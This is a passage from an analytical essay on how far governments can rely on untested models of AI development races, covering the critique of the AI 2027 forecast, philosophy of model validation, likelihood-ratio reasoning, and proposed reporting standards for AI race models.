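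A curve can be useful for a year or two even if it eventually breaks down. But titotal also found that this one fitted past data poorly once the forecasters added a further speed-up from AI helping with AI research. That speed-up implied much faster progress in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the benefit of AI tools over that period at only 3 to 30 percent.

Two of the other problems concerned presentation. A widely shared graph of past progress and the predicted future did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model, and after comparing it with actual runs he agreed that it wasn't representative. The forecasters also described their second method as fitting a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the program never used the result. Instead, they entered their own estimates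 of the date, which Lifland said the curve had informed.

To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves, each of which fits the record if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. With only 11 data points, even two curves with three adjustable numbers each could fit the past almost equally well, yet by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

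The forecasters handled this criticism well. They had published their code, Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out, and they paid its author a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They still defended their main conclusions, and argued that publishing a flawed model is better than publishing dates with no reasoning behind them, because critics can examine the model. That is a good argument for publishing the model, but it doesn't make the model's dates more reliable.

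The critique doesn't show that the dates were wrong either. In mid-2026 the forecasters judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in their story. Even though they were grading themselves, this is a respectable result for a detailed scenario written more than a year earlier. It is stronger evidence for their general judgement than for the equation, because several of the six curves also predicted rapid progress.

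### What happened to the dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* misled many people. *AI 2027* presented 2027 as a plausible year, but none of its authors thought it was the median date, with the forecast AI equally likely to arrive before or after it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. People who read only the story would not have known about this disagreement.

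The forecasters then revised their dates several times. In June 2025 Lifland released an updated model that treated the 10 percent figure as uncertain, and the median in his preferred version moved to 2030. Another model followed around the end of the year, and news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had pushed back his timeline. *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, a typical summary from The Gentle Light, says the forecast for fully autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gives 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence.

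The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and other outlets had made substantial errors. Comparing a new forecast with the year in the AI 2027 scenario exaggerates the change, because that year was never the authors' median forecast.

A few months later the dates moved the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The original forecast used a different milestone, the superhuman coder, so even a careful journalist could easily compare dates for two different milestones. Because the median moved by more than a year in one quarter, officials have reason to plan for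 a wide range of dates, including early ones.

### How far the models have reached governments

*AI 2027* reached influential people. Within weeks its website had almost a million visitors, and its authors had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation in Washington. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. The story may have made him take the danger more seriously, but he still doubted a pause for the familiar reason that a rival might carry on.

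There is much less evidence that governments have used the formal race models. No law, regulation or official cost-benefit analysis appears to rest on one, but governments have based decisions on epidemic simulations and climate-economy models.

Officials have described AI development as a race without relying on a model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compared AI with the nuclear arms race and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That recommendation depends on the assumptions that being first is worth a great deal and that an American programme wouldn't make the race much more dangerous. The commission would have had to state both assumptions to use a race model, though the model couldn't have shown that either was true.

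RAND writes for policymakers, and Martin and Kelly published their proposals in *Just Security*, a journal that national security lawyers read. Neither fact shows that an official changed a decision because of a model. A lack of citations doesn't prove that models had no influence, because advisers can describe a result in a briefing that leaves no public record. Outsiders then can't check whether the officials heard the model's assumptions along with its conclusion.

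## How much weight each kind of result deserves

Nobody has yet been able to compare an AI race model with the outcome of a race. Philosophers, economists and modellers disagree about how much people can learn from an untested model, and their arguments help determine how much such a model should change a policymaker's mind.

### What an untested model can teach

The most sceptical view comes from the earth sciences. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that no one can show a model of a natural system to be true. They use "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is a much stronger requirement than checking its code.

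Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding research and challenging accepted ideas. One of their reasons is that models always leave things out, so a failed prediction doesn't prove a model false. A writer who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains might still go out because of a death in the family. The promise was incomplete rather than false. A correct prediction doesn't prove a model true either, since the writer might have stayed at home revising even on a sunny day. Different models can give the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel out, as some did in the projections for England's exit from lockdown. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five groundwater studies in which no model had predicted the future accurately.

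The logic is sound, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as they acknowledge, so it gives no reason to trust an AI race model less than a weather forecast. They also point out that confirmation is a matter of degree, and this does give a reason. Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths have been compared with actual events thousands of times, while AI race modellers have only a few historical analogies.

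Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues for asking whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is true, because modellers usually know from the start that it isn't. A model is adequate for a purpose if a particular kind of user, working in a particular way and setting, is very likely to achieve a stated aim with it. Climate scientists already work like this. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

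A direct way to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose is to use it repeatedly and count the successes, for example by comparing a wind farm's predicted and actual output. Testing a model of a nuclear accident this way would require real accidents. Its users can instead check whether it predicts how other materials spread in other places, but success on flat land is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills. If no convincing test is available, Parker suggests considering a less demanding purpose, such as showing what is possible.

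This philosophical account is the most useful one for policymakers because it requires people to say what a model is for before they praise it. But it gives no rule for combining the evidence. Parker describes a Dutch team that built a model to compare water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The team checked parts of the model against past data and asked experts whether its responses were plausible, then declared it adequate without explaining why those checks were enough. Expert opinion would be an even weaker check on models of AI races, because many of the experts probably learned to think about the race from the same models.

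Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds that the approach can break down when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but AI race modellers have a similar problem, because they can't judge whether a model is adequate for a speech a minister will give two years later.

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) defends simple models that nobody has tested. One example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of p, owners sell only cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers value any car at 1.5 times what its owner does, so they would pay only 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p on average. This is less than the price,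 so nobody trades.

Akerlof offered no data on real used-car markets. Sugden argues that readers still learned something about them, because they could imagine a real market working like Akerlof's model and the lesson didn't seem to depend on arbitrary details. In his view, readers generalized from the model to real markets, much as someone who has seen segregation in seven American cities expects it in an eighth.

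The complete absence of trade depends on how much more buyers value cars than owners do. If buyers valued them at more than twice as much, every car could sell. But hidden information doesn't increase trade at any ratio of the two values, so the model supports a claim about the direction of the effect much better than a claim about its size.

It is too easy to build a credible model of an AI race. A model in which companies choose their precautions once is believable, and so is one in which they keep reacting to each other, yet the two can give opposite answers on transparency. Drawing conclusions about the real world from a model is also safer when people have already seen what the model explains. Readers of Schelling's segregation model could look at segregated cities, but nobody has seen an AI race under a limit on computing power.

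### The prisoner's dilemma in the trenches

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova examine what they consider the most famous detailed application of the prisoner's dilemma. In the First World War, soldiers on the Western Front often arranged informal truces with the enemy against their commanders' wishes. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and answers each attack in kind. His most striking evidence was that cooperation collapsed when commanders began to order raids, which soldiers could not fake.

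The game leaves out much of the history that Axelrod relied on. Soldiers typically retaliated about three times as hard as the original breach. They came to see keeping a truce as a moral duty, which made it last longer. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and the game doesn't explain why. The soldiers also understood that if they held back, the enemy would too, so the game added little to what they already knew.

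Northcott and Alexandrova show convincingly that an event's resemblance to a prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain it. They accept that one case can't show that the game never explains anything, but theirs is stronger evidence because it was supposed to be one of the game's successes. They also judge the game by whether it explains particular events, and a minister may not need such an explanation. It can be enough to know that an agreement without inspections might fail even if both sides would like it to last.

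Their complaint that the game taught the soldiers nothing new also applies to some AI race models. Commentators already say AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that only repeats this adds little. Laufer and colleagues' finding that a safety rule can lower safety even when companies already meet it is more useful because it is much less obvious.

### Hidden models

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) points out that critics of modelling use models too, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is relying on assumptions about how it works. An explicit model lets other people see those assumptions, change them and find out which ones matter. The paper also lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is to explain, as plate tectonics explains earthquakes even though it can't be used to predict when the next one will strike. Another is to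 find out what data to collect, as when physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore every AI race model and trust common sense. But writing a model down makes its mistakes easier to find without making its conclusions more likely to be true. An unwritten model can also contain more knowledge than a written one. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, British vets knew which herds had a river between them and the nearest infected farm, but the national culling rule took little account of this.

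### From a result to a change of mind

None of these arguments says how much a particular result should change anyone's confidence. The likelihood ratio does:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the claim is false

To apply it, convert the probability of the claim into odds by dividing it by the probability that the claim is false. A probability of 50 percent, for example, is odds of 1. Then multiply:

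new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a competent team builds a model and finds that disclosing AI companies' capabilities lowers the risk of an accident. Suppose also that this finding depends on one assumption, such as how likely a small lead is to win the race, and that no data favour one value over another. If teams choose the value out of habit or for convenience, they are as likely to find that disclosure helps when it really helps as when it does harm. The ratio of the first probability to the second is then 1, however rigorous the mathematics. It rises above 1 only if something about the real world guided the choice.

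Suppose, purely for illustration, that modellers have a slight understanding of how real races work, so 60 percent of teams would find that disclosure helps if it really does, and 50 percent would find that it helps even if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The table shows how the estimate changes for someone who starts with a 50 percent probability that disclosure helps.

| Evidence that disclosure helps | New odds | New confidence |
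|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.2 | 54.5% |
| Three independent models | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728 | 63.3% |
| Three models that mostly share the deciding assumption | 1.2 × 1.0105 × 1.0105 = 1.225 | 55.1% |

In the last row, the second and third teams copy the first team's deciding assumption nine times out of ten and choose their own the rest of the time. Each agrees with the first team 96 percent of the time if the claim is true and 95 percent of the time if it is false, a ratio of about 1.01. Together, the two extra papers raise confidence by about half a percentage point.

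The same paper can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. A correct proof that disclosure can lower risk under some set of assumptions is close to conclusive evidence for that claim, because no such proof could exist if the claim were false. The same proof may provide almost no evidence that disclosure would lower risk among today's AI companies.

Whether a small change in confidence matters depends on the decision. A policy is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, which happens when

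probability that the claim is true > harm if false / (benefit if true + harm if false)

Suppose disclosure would do 48 units of good if the claim is true and 52 units of harm if it is false. A regulator should then require disclosure only if its confidence in the claim is above 52 percent, so one model that raises confidence from 50 to about 55 percent changes the decision. If the figures are 70 and 30, the threshold is 30 percent, and the regulator should require disclosure without consulting any model. A model with the opposite finding and equal weight would lower confidence only to about 45 percent, which is still above the threshold.

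The first of these decisions is less secure than it looks, because any ratio above 52 / 48, or about 1.08, would change it. Nobody can judge an AI race model precisely enough to tell whether its ratio is 1.05 or 1.2.

### A scale of claims

Asking how strong a claim each model's results can support makes more sense than giving the model an overall grade. The scale below runs from the least to the most demanding claim.

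| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| **Possible:** this mechanism can occur | A correct proof or a repeatable simulation, with believable assumptions and an effect that doesn't depend on one unusual setting |
| **Likely direction:** this change probably raises, or lowers, the risk | The same direction under other reasonable structural assumptions, plus observations that the mechanism operates in companies or states |
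| **Better policy:** this policy beats that one | The same ranking across plausible inputs and structures, with the main costs of both policies included, plus evidence of how those affected would respond |
| **Size:** the effect is this large | Measured inputs, and predictions made in advance that proved accurate, with reliable uncertainty ranges |

The order is not strict. A simulation can rank two policies correctly even if it gets both death tolls wrong. It can also get the direction of each policy's effect right and still rank them wrongly. An AI race modeller comparing a licensing scheme with a tax has to know roughly how much each would change behaviour and what each would cost.

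Health researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. More than 110 organisations use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues extend it to evidence from models, after a 2017 workshop of modellers and health scientists. They conclude that the usual grounds for doubt still apply, namely bias, indirect relevance, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates and selective reporting. Confidence can also rise, for example when an effect is very large or grows with the dose.

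Brozek and colleagues also separate uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about the model itself. AI race models have both. Nobody has measured how decisive the race is, and theorists disagree about whether companies choose their precautions once or keep adjusting them. Better data would reduce the uncertainty about inputs but might not reduce the uncertainty about the model.

The same reasons for doubt apply here. Experiments in which strangers compete for £2 are only indirect evidence of how chief executives behave, and the models give inconsistent results on transparency. Selective reporting is harder to detect, because a theorist can quickly try several assumptions and publish the most interesting result.

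GRADE rates how certain an estimate is, so it best suits claims about the size of an effect. By its standards, almost any estimate of what a policy would do to an AI race would probably have very low certainty. That rating would be fair, but unlike the scale of claims, it would not distinguish a conclusion that holds in most of the models from one that holds in a single model. GRADE also rates each important outcome separately, which is worth copying because a policy might reliably delay advanced AI while making it more dangerous when it arrives.

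### Where the main conclusions stand

The table gives the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each conclusion. The last two rows are included for comparison.

| Conclusion | Strongest supported claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition erodes precautions | Likely direction | Most models agree, and two developers have written competitors' conduct into their safety policies |
| Disclosing capabilities makes a race safer, or more dangerous | Possible, both ways | The answer reverses with enmity and decisiveness, which nobody has measured |
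| Checking that rivals keep an agreement makes restraint easier | Possible | It works only within a range of danger that nobody can locate |
| Weak safety rules backfire | Possible | The support is a proof about a supply chain, not data on developers |
| Limits on computing power make advanced AI safer | Possible | The answer depends on the number of firms and on who does the safety research |
| Suppressing Covid-19 in March 2020 would prevent more Covid-19 deaths than doing nothing | Better policy | The gap was far larger than the known errors |
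| Further warming lowers world income | Likely direction | Several methods find losses but disagree widely about their size |

The grade for competition is the most open to dispute. The models agree partly because their authors assume that precautions slow a developer down. Rivals have also copied each other's safety policies, and OpenAI paused some training in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone and gave competition as one of its reasons, and players in the online experiment tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves. Together, this evidence makes it likely that competition reduces precautions that take time or computing power and that customers don't notice, such as protection against spies. It doesn't show how much safety is lost or which policy would restore it.

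Transparency needs two rows because publishing companies' capabilities is a different policy from checking whether companies keep a promise. Anyone who cites "the models" for or against transparency in general has probably treated these two policies as one.

The result on weak rules is the best example of how an untested model can be useful. The proof shows that a modest rule can do harm, which a legislator might reasonably have assumed was impossible, but it doesn't establish whether a particular bill would backfire.

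The case for limiting computing power is stronger when the goal is to gain time than when it is to make AI safer, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the limits delay AGI whether there are few firms or many.

The epidemic comparison gets a higher grade because CovidSim's worst simulated death toll under the strictest policy was still far below the toll without any policy, although its exact tolls deserved little confidence. The grade applies only to deaths from Covid-19, because the model did not include the harm that restrictions did to schooling and jobs. The climate conclusion covers only the direction of the effect, because estimates of the income lost at 3 degrees of warming differ by a factor of about three.

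### When the stakes are extreme

Someone who fears a catastrophe can object that waiting for better evidence is dangerous. Waiting is a decision to leave things as they are, and if the race is heading for disaster, the evidence may arrive too late to prevent it.

The threshold formula supports this objection for some policies. A policy that would do 99 units of good if it works and 1 unit of harm if it doesn't is worthwhile when its chance of working is above 1 percent. Safety tests that take a company a few weeks might meet this threshold if they could prevent a catastrophe. A government would then have good reason to act even without a race model, so the weakness of the models would not justify delay.

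But high stakes don't lower the threshold if the policy could also cause the catastrophe. In the disclosure example, multiplying both the 48 and the 52 by a million leaves the threshold at 52 percent. Disclosure might prevent a disaster by slowing a race or cause one by speeding it up, and the size of the disaster is no reason to prefer one risk to the other. The same is true of a limit on computing power if it could make advanced AI more dangerous.

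The objection has more force in close decisions. With the original figures of 48 and 52, a regulator who trusts the single model and requires disclosure can expect a net gain of about 2.5 units compared with doing nothing. That is small next to the roughly 50 units at stake either way, but if each unit stands for 10,000 lives, the gain is about 25,000 lives, too many to ignore just because the evidence is weak. A regulator who has to decide today and has nothing better is right to use the model. But if the model's true ratio is 1.05, requiring disclosure has an expected loss of about 0.8 units, or 8,000 lives. High stakes therefore make better evidence more valuable as well as making action more urgent.

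How long to wait depends on what evidence is likely to arrive. In December 2021, British ministers could expect better data on Omicron's severity within weeks, so a short delay had obvious benefits and risks. Evaluators inside AI companies might find out within months how quickly one company learns of another's progress, so a government could sensibly postpone a decision that depends on this. Waiting for a reliable probability of catastrophe would make much less sense, because no research now under way is likely to produce one.

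## Standards for using AI race models in governance

Several professions that depend on models have written rules for checking and reporting them, usually after an expensive or embarrassing failure. AI race modellers can take much of what they need from these rules, although there is little evidence of how well the rules work.

### Rules in other fields

In October 2012 the British government cancelled the award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in its analysis. Officials had used a model built for another purpose to work out how much financial backing the bidders needed, and they had mistaken inflation-adjusted figures for unadjusted ones. The errors cost taxpayers at least £50 million. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, then reviewed the government's models, and his review led to *The Aqua Book* (2015), a guide for analysts.

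The current edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) covers all government analysis, including work that departments buy from outside. Someone independent of the analysts must check every piece of analysis, and should check more thoroughly where an error would do more harm. Analysts should log who made each assumption and why, and can set a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the model. These checks don't catch everything. The Department for Education designed a method for departments to assess their own quality assurance, yet it still miscalculated its school funding for 2024–25 by about £370 million.

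Ecologists created the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) because published descriptions of agent-based models were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the models. It sets a standard order for describing a model's purpose, its actors and what they do at each step. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) contains the latest version, in which modellers are also asked to name the real-world patterns by which others can judge the model. Grimm and colleagues admit that many ODD descriptions are still too vague, partly because modellers describe what they think the program does instead of what it does. The overall share of papers using the protocol has changed little since 2011.

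Simulations that use language models as actors are even harder to rebuild. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 of them and found that in 77 percent of cases readers could not fully determine how the modellers had built the prompts and interpreted the answers. They also rebuilt one simulation and found that leaving out an instruction to answer as an outside observer raised the share of runs that settled on one particular outcome from 35 to 100 percent. They used a different language model from the original, so the effect in the original simulation may have been smaller.

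Disease modellers drew up the EPIFORGE checklist after a review found that forecasts of the Zika epidemic varied in how well others could reproduce them. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to share their data and code or say why they can't, compare their results with a simple benchmark, and explain the uncertainty in plain words.

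Researchers often don't follow checklists like this. *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* examined 199 studies that used blood tests to estimate how many people had had Covid-19. The median study met only 48 percent of a similar guideline's requirements, though some of the studies predate the guideline. Pollett and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improves when journals require a checklist. Outsiders can also check compliance easily. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease, turned EPIFORGE into a score out of 18.

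US bank supervisors issued guidance on models in 2011, after a financial crisis in which models had made risky products look safe. Central to the guidance was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. The next year, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades whose risk a new model had understated. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, in which staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

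The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version in April and keeps the idea of effective challenge. But supervisors will not criticize banks merely for ignoring the guidance, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank supervisor, confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) wrote the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in response to the Covid-19 pandemic. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about their values, avoid false precision and admit ignorance. In one of their examples, the projection of 510,000 British deaths, varying only one input gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. They offer no means of enforcement and note that few disease modellers had adopted earlier guidelines.

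None of this shows that the rules improve decisions by governments or banks. The Education and JPMorgan cases do show that an organisation can have a checking procedure and still miss a simple error. Rules for AI race models should therefore produce something outsiders can check, and someone should have the power to reject a model.

### Eight standards for AI race models

Each standard in the table responds to a failure that has already happened. The costs are rough guesses.

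| Standard | Failure it answers | Who applies it | Likely cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, its conditions and its use in one sentence | A public article advised governments to regulate short AI races first but left out when this helps | Modellers | An hour | An outsider can say what would make the sentence false |
| 2. Publish code, data and proofs | Outsiders could not check the original CovidSim program before its results influenced policy | Modellers | Days to weeks | A stranger reproduces the main result |
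| 3. Give a source for every parameter, or mark it as chosen | Energy modellers set minimum costs for solar power that turned out far too high | Modellers | Days | A reader traces five parameters picked at random |
| 4. Report the smallest change that reverses the advice | Closing schools raised or lowered deaths in CovidSim depending on what the government did next | Modellers, then a paid critic | One to four weeks | The critic publishes every change tried |
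| 5. Have a second team rebuild the model | Central banks adopted a climate damage estimate that depended on faulty data from one country | Whoever wants to use the result | Weeks to months | The second team publishes its program and any differences |
| 6. Register predictions before the data arrive | Researchers adjusted a race model to fit an experiment after seeing the results | Modellers | A day | A public registry shows the date |
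| 7. Disclose who paid and who chose the scenarios | Omicron modellers simulated what officials asked for, which left out much milder disease | Modellers and clients | An hour | The client publishes its request |
| 8. Keep the conditions in every summary | News outlets reported a modelled estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths as fact | Press officers and officials | A duller headline | Someone outside the project compares the summary with the one-sentence claim |

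A government department could enforce all eight standards by citing a race model in an official assessment only if a one-page statement covers them. Journals could require the standards that modellers can meet on their own.

Unlike an ordinary sensitivity analysis, the search for a reversal (standard 4) starts from the advice. The modeller asks what would have to be true for the opposite advice to be right, then changes the model until it gives that advice. Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying uncertain equations and inputs together. When three of them did this for estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate in future, the results varied more than fivefold. But modellers can vary only what somebody thought to include, so the client should also pay a critic who disagrees with the advice.

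Language models can reduce the work of rebuilding a model (standard 5). According to *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), they could turn a structured description into code orders of magnitude faster than people, although people would still have to review and test it thoroughly. The second team should work from the description without looking at the original code, and preferably use a different language model from any used for the original, since two programs written by the same language model may contain the same misreading. If the rebuild fails, the modellers still learn what their description left out.

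Under standard 3, a source can be a measurement, but "expert survey", "borrowed from a study of patent races" and "chosen for illustration" are also acceptable entries, because they let a reader quickly see how much of the model rests on data.

A few wording rules would prevent most of the problems with summaries (standard 8). A sentence that reports a result should include the words "in the model" and the condition the result depends on. Every number needs a range. Summaries should use "shows" and "finds" only for observations of real companies. The University of Chicago's headline, for example, could have read "In a new model, competition pushes AI firms to favour speed over safety", which is about as long as the original and tells readers that the evidence comes from a model.

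### What each grade of result permits

Officials also need to know how they may use a result that meets the standards. The four grades here come from the scale of claims, which runs from "possible" to "size".

| Grade | What officials may use it for | Example | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Raising a question and choosing what to measure | Asking whether a bill that covers only specialist companies would lead AI developers to cut their safety work | Rejecting the bill |
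| Likely direction | Deciding where to look first | Sending inspectors to check precautions that customers don't notice, such as protection against spies | Choosing licensing over liability |
| Better policy | Comparing options | No AI race model qualifies yet | Setting the size of a fine |
| Size | Setting a numerical threshold | No AI race model qualifies yet | Applying the number outside the conditions in which it was accurate |

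Choosing what to measure is currently the most valuable of these uses. For example, the models' results on transparency depend on decisiveness, so a government could fund research on how often the leading developer keeps its lead, even though the models can't establish whether it should require disclosure.

An official who uses a weak model to break a tie between two policies should describe the choice as a judgement made under uncertainty, not as something the model established. A government that has announced that "the modelling" supports its policy will find it harder to change that policy later.

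No race model can justify a particular number, such as the amount of computing power above which a developer needs a licence. If governments have to pick one anyway, they can base it on what inspectors can monitor and how many companies it would cover, and disclose that basis.

### A standing comparison exercise

AI race modellers could copy the epidemic forecasting hubs, in which many teams answered the same questions in the same format. A university or standards body could host the exercise with government money, provided that the government had no say over the results. Twice a year the host would put the same questions to at least five teams that use different kinds of model. The first round might ask:

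- If companies learn within one month instead of six that a rival has sped up, do they test their systems for longer?
- If one of two leading developers must test for eight weeks, what does the other do?
- If a government cuts the computing power available for the largest training runs by a quarter, does the share spent on safety rise or fall?
- If developers have to insure against harm to outsiders, do they release new systems later?

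Each team would submit an answer, the probability that it is right, and the assumption most likely to reverse it. Each team would then rerun its model using the assumptions the other teams named. If two teams disagree about transparency only because one assumes that companies can respond to each other, they will learn this within a week. The host should also report which assumptions the teams share, so that nobody treats answers based on the same assumptions as independent.

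Nobody can score most of these answers until a government adopts the policy. The teams should also forecast things that will happen either way, such as how many weeks each developer will test its next major system. A team of forecasters without a formal model should take part too, and a simple baseline would predict the same number of weeks as last time. Officials should know if neither the modellers nor the forecasters beat that baseline.

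The exercise would need data that only the companies hold, including several of the observable quantities that race models lack. Each developer would have to supply:

- the dates on which it finished training each major system, first used it internally and released it
- the weeks, staff and computing power it spent on each precaution
- the number of agent runs, incidents and near misses
- the number of staged breaches and how many its monitors caught
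- the dates on which managers learned of a rival's advance, with any changes to testing plans in the following month

The last item is the most useful because it would show how developers respond to one another. It is also the most sensitive because companies that exchange release plans may break competition law, so the host must never pass one company's data to another. Evaluators already working inside the companies could keep the data there, run the teams' programs on it and publish only the scores.

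The exercise would take years to identify a good model. Suppose five developers each release four major systems a year, and each team predicts whether testing time will go up or down for each release. That gives each team 20 predictions a year. A team that is right 70 percent of the time would get about 14 correct, but a team that tosses a coin has a 6 percent chance of doing at least as well. If ten teams all toss coins, the chance that at least one of them gets 14 or more is about 45 percent. After two years, the chance that at least one of them is right 70 percent of the time or more falls to about 8 percent. Identifying a good model would take longer in practice, because the same news can affect all five developers at once. The first few rounds would be more useful for finding out why the models disagree.

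### The Han model on one page

Filling in the statement for *To regulate or not* shows what a policymaker would get. One entry requires a calculation. In the original model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Suppose instead that each disaster also costs the public k times the value of the prize. In a race between two unsafe companies, each wins half the prize with probability 1 − p and causes the public loss with probability p. Both amounts count s times as much per round, because the race ends s times sooner. Safe development is then better for companies and the public together if

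1/2 > s × [(1 − p)/2 − pk], which gives p > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + 2k)

At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33 if the public loses nothing, 0.11 if it loses as much as the prize is worth, and 0.016 if it loses ten times that. The threshold would be higher if the public also gained from getting the technology sooner.

| Item | Entry for the Han model |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a short race in which the winner takes everything and companies copy whoever earns more, making all companies develop safely raises their average payoff only if a reckless company's chance of ruining itself is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) |
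| Intended use | Asking whether a particular AI market needs regulation, and choosing what to measure there |
| Grade | Possible |
| Code and proofs | The supplement derives both thresholds; the modellers should add a link to the simulation code |
| Sources for parameters | None measured. Chosen: speed gain 1.5, prize 10,000, income per round 4, cost of precautions 1, race length 100 or 1,000,000 rounds, population 100. Varied: the chances of disaster and of detection |
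| What reverses the advice | At s = 1.5 and p = 0.2, the model counts against regulation. It supports regulation if each disaster costs the public as much as the prize is worth, or if the modeller counts the total payoff from one race instead of the average per round |
| Independent rebuilding | An outsider can rework the short-race thresholds by hand; a second team should rebuild the population simulation |
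| Registered predictions | None about real companies. In a later experiment with people, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not reduce unsafe play |
| Funding and scenarios | The Future of Life Institute supported three of the four authors, who also had Portuguese and European research grants. The authors set the scenarios |
| Permitted summary | "In a simplified model, regulating an AI race can help or harm the companies in it, depending on risks that nobody has measured" |
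| Review date | When a developer publishes what it gains in speed by skipping precautions, or after two years |

A minister could read this statement in five minutes and would probably not use the model to decide on a bill about advanced AI. The statement doesn't make the paper look bad, because it presents a clear result about a simple kind of race. It also lists what an agency should find out before it writes rules: the speed gain, the risk to a reckless company and the possible harm to the public.

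The entry on parameters also helps readers of later papers, who could easily mistake numbers they see in several papers for established estimates. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, for example, uses the same prize, income per round and race lengths as the earlier paper, which makes the two easier to compare.

The paper's warning that regulation can do harm is mild evidence that its funder, the Future of Life Institute, did not dictate the result. Given the institute's campaigning, a reader might expect research it paid for to favour regulation.

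### Urgent decisions

Applying eight standards could seriously delay advice when a government has only days to act, because rebuilding a model can take months. Other fields already make exceptions for urgent cases. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank examines the model's limitations more closely, tells the people affected about them and considers restricting the model's use. British analysts who run out of time should list the checks they have missed.

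AI race modellers could use a short form with five entries:

1. the claim and its conditions, in one sentence
2. the least certain number that the result depends on
3. the assumption most likely to reverse the advice
4. who asked for the work and who chose the scenarios
5. an expiry date, no more than 30 days away

The modeller can fill in this form within an hour, and someone who did not work on the model should spend another hour trying to prove it wrong. When the form expires, the government must either get the full statement or stop citing the result.

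The form has to accompany the numbers. The government published the Omicron modellers' explanatory statement of December 2021 too late. A short form at the top of the ministers' briefing would have put the uncertainty about Omicron's severity next to the projected deaths.

### Small teams and large institutions

A large research institute or an AI company can pay for a second team, but a graduate student can't. Requiring every modeller to meet all eight standards before publishing would keep some of the people most likely to notice a mistake from publishing at all. Eglen, the Edinburgh physicists and titotal all did useful checks without running a large modelling institute.

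The standards should therefore apply when someone wants to use a model in a decision, and the user should pay for the expensive checks. A student would publish the code, the sources and the one-sentence claim. If a ministry then wanted to base a rule on the result, it would commission the critic and the rebuild. The amount of checking should depend on the stakes, as it does under the Aqua Book.

AI companies would still have some advantage, because they have the best data about themselves and could publish impressive models that nobody else can test. A regulator should treat a result from private data as unchecked until an evaluator has run a rival team's model on the same data.

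### Arguments that use no model

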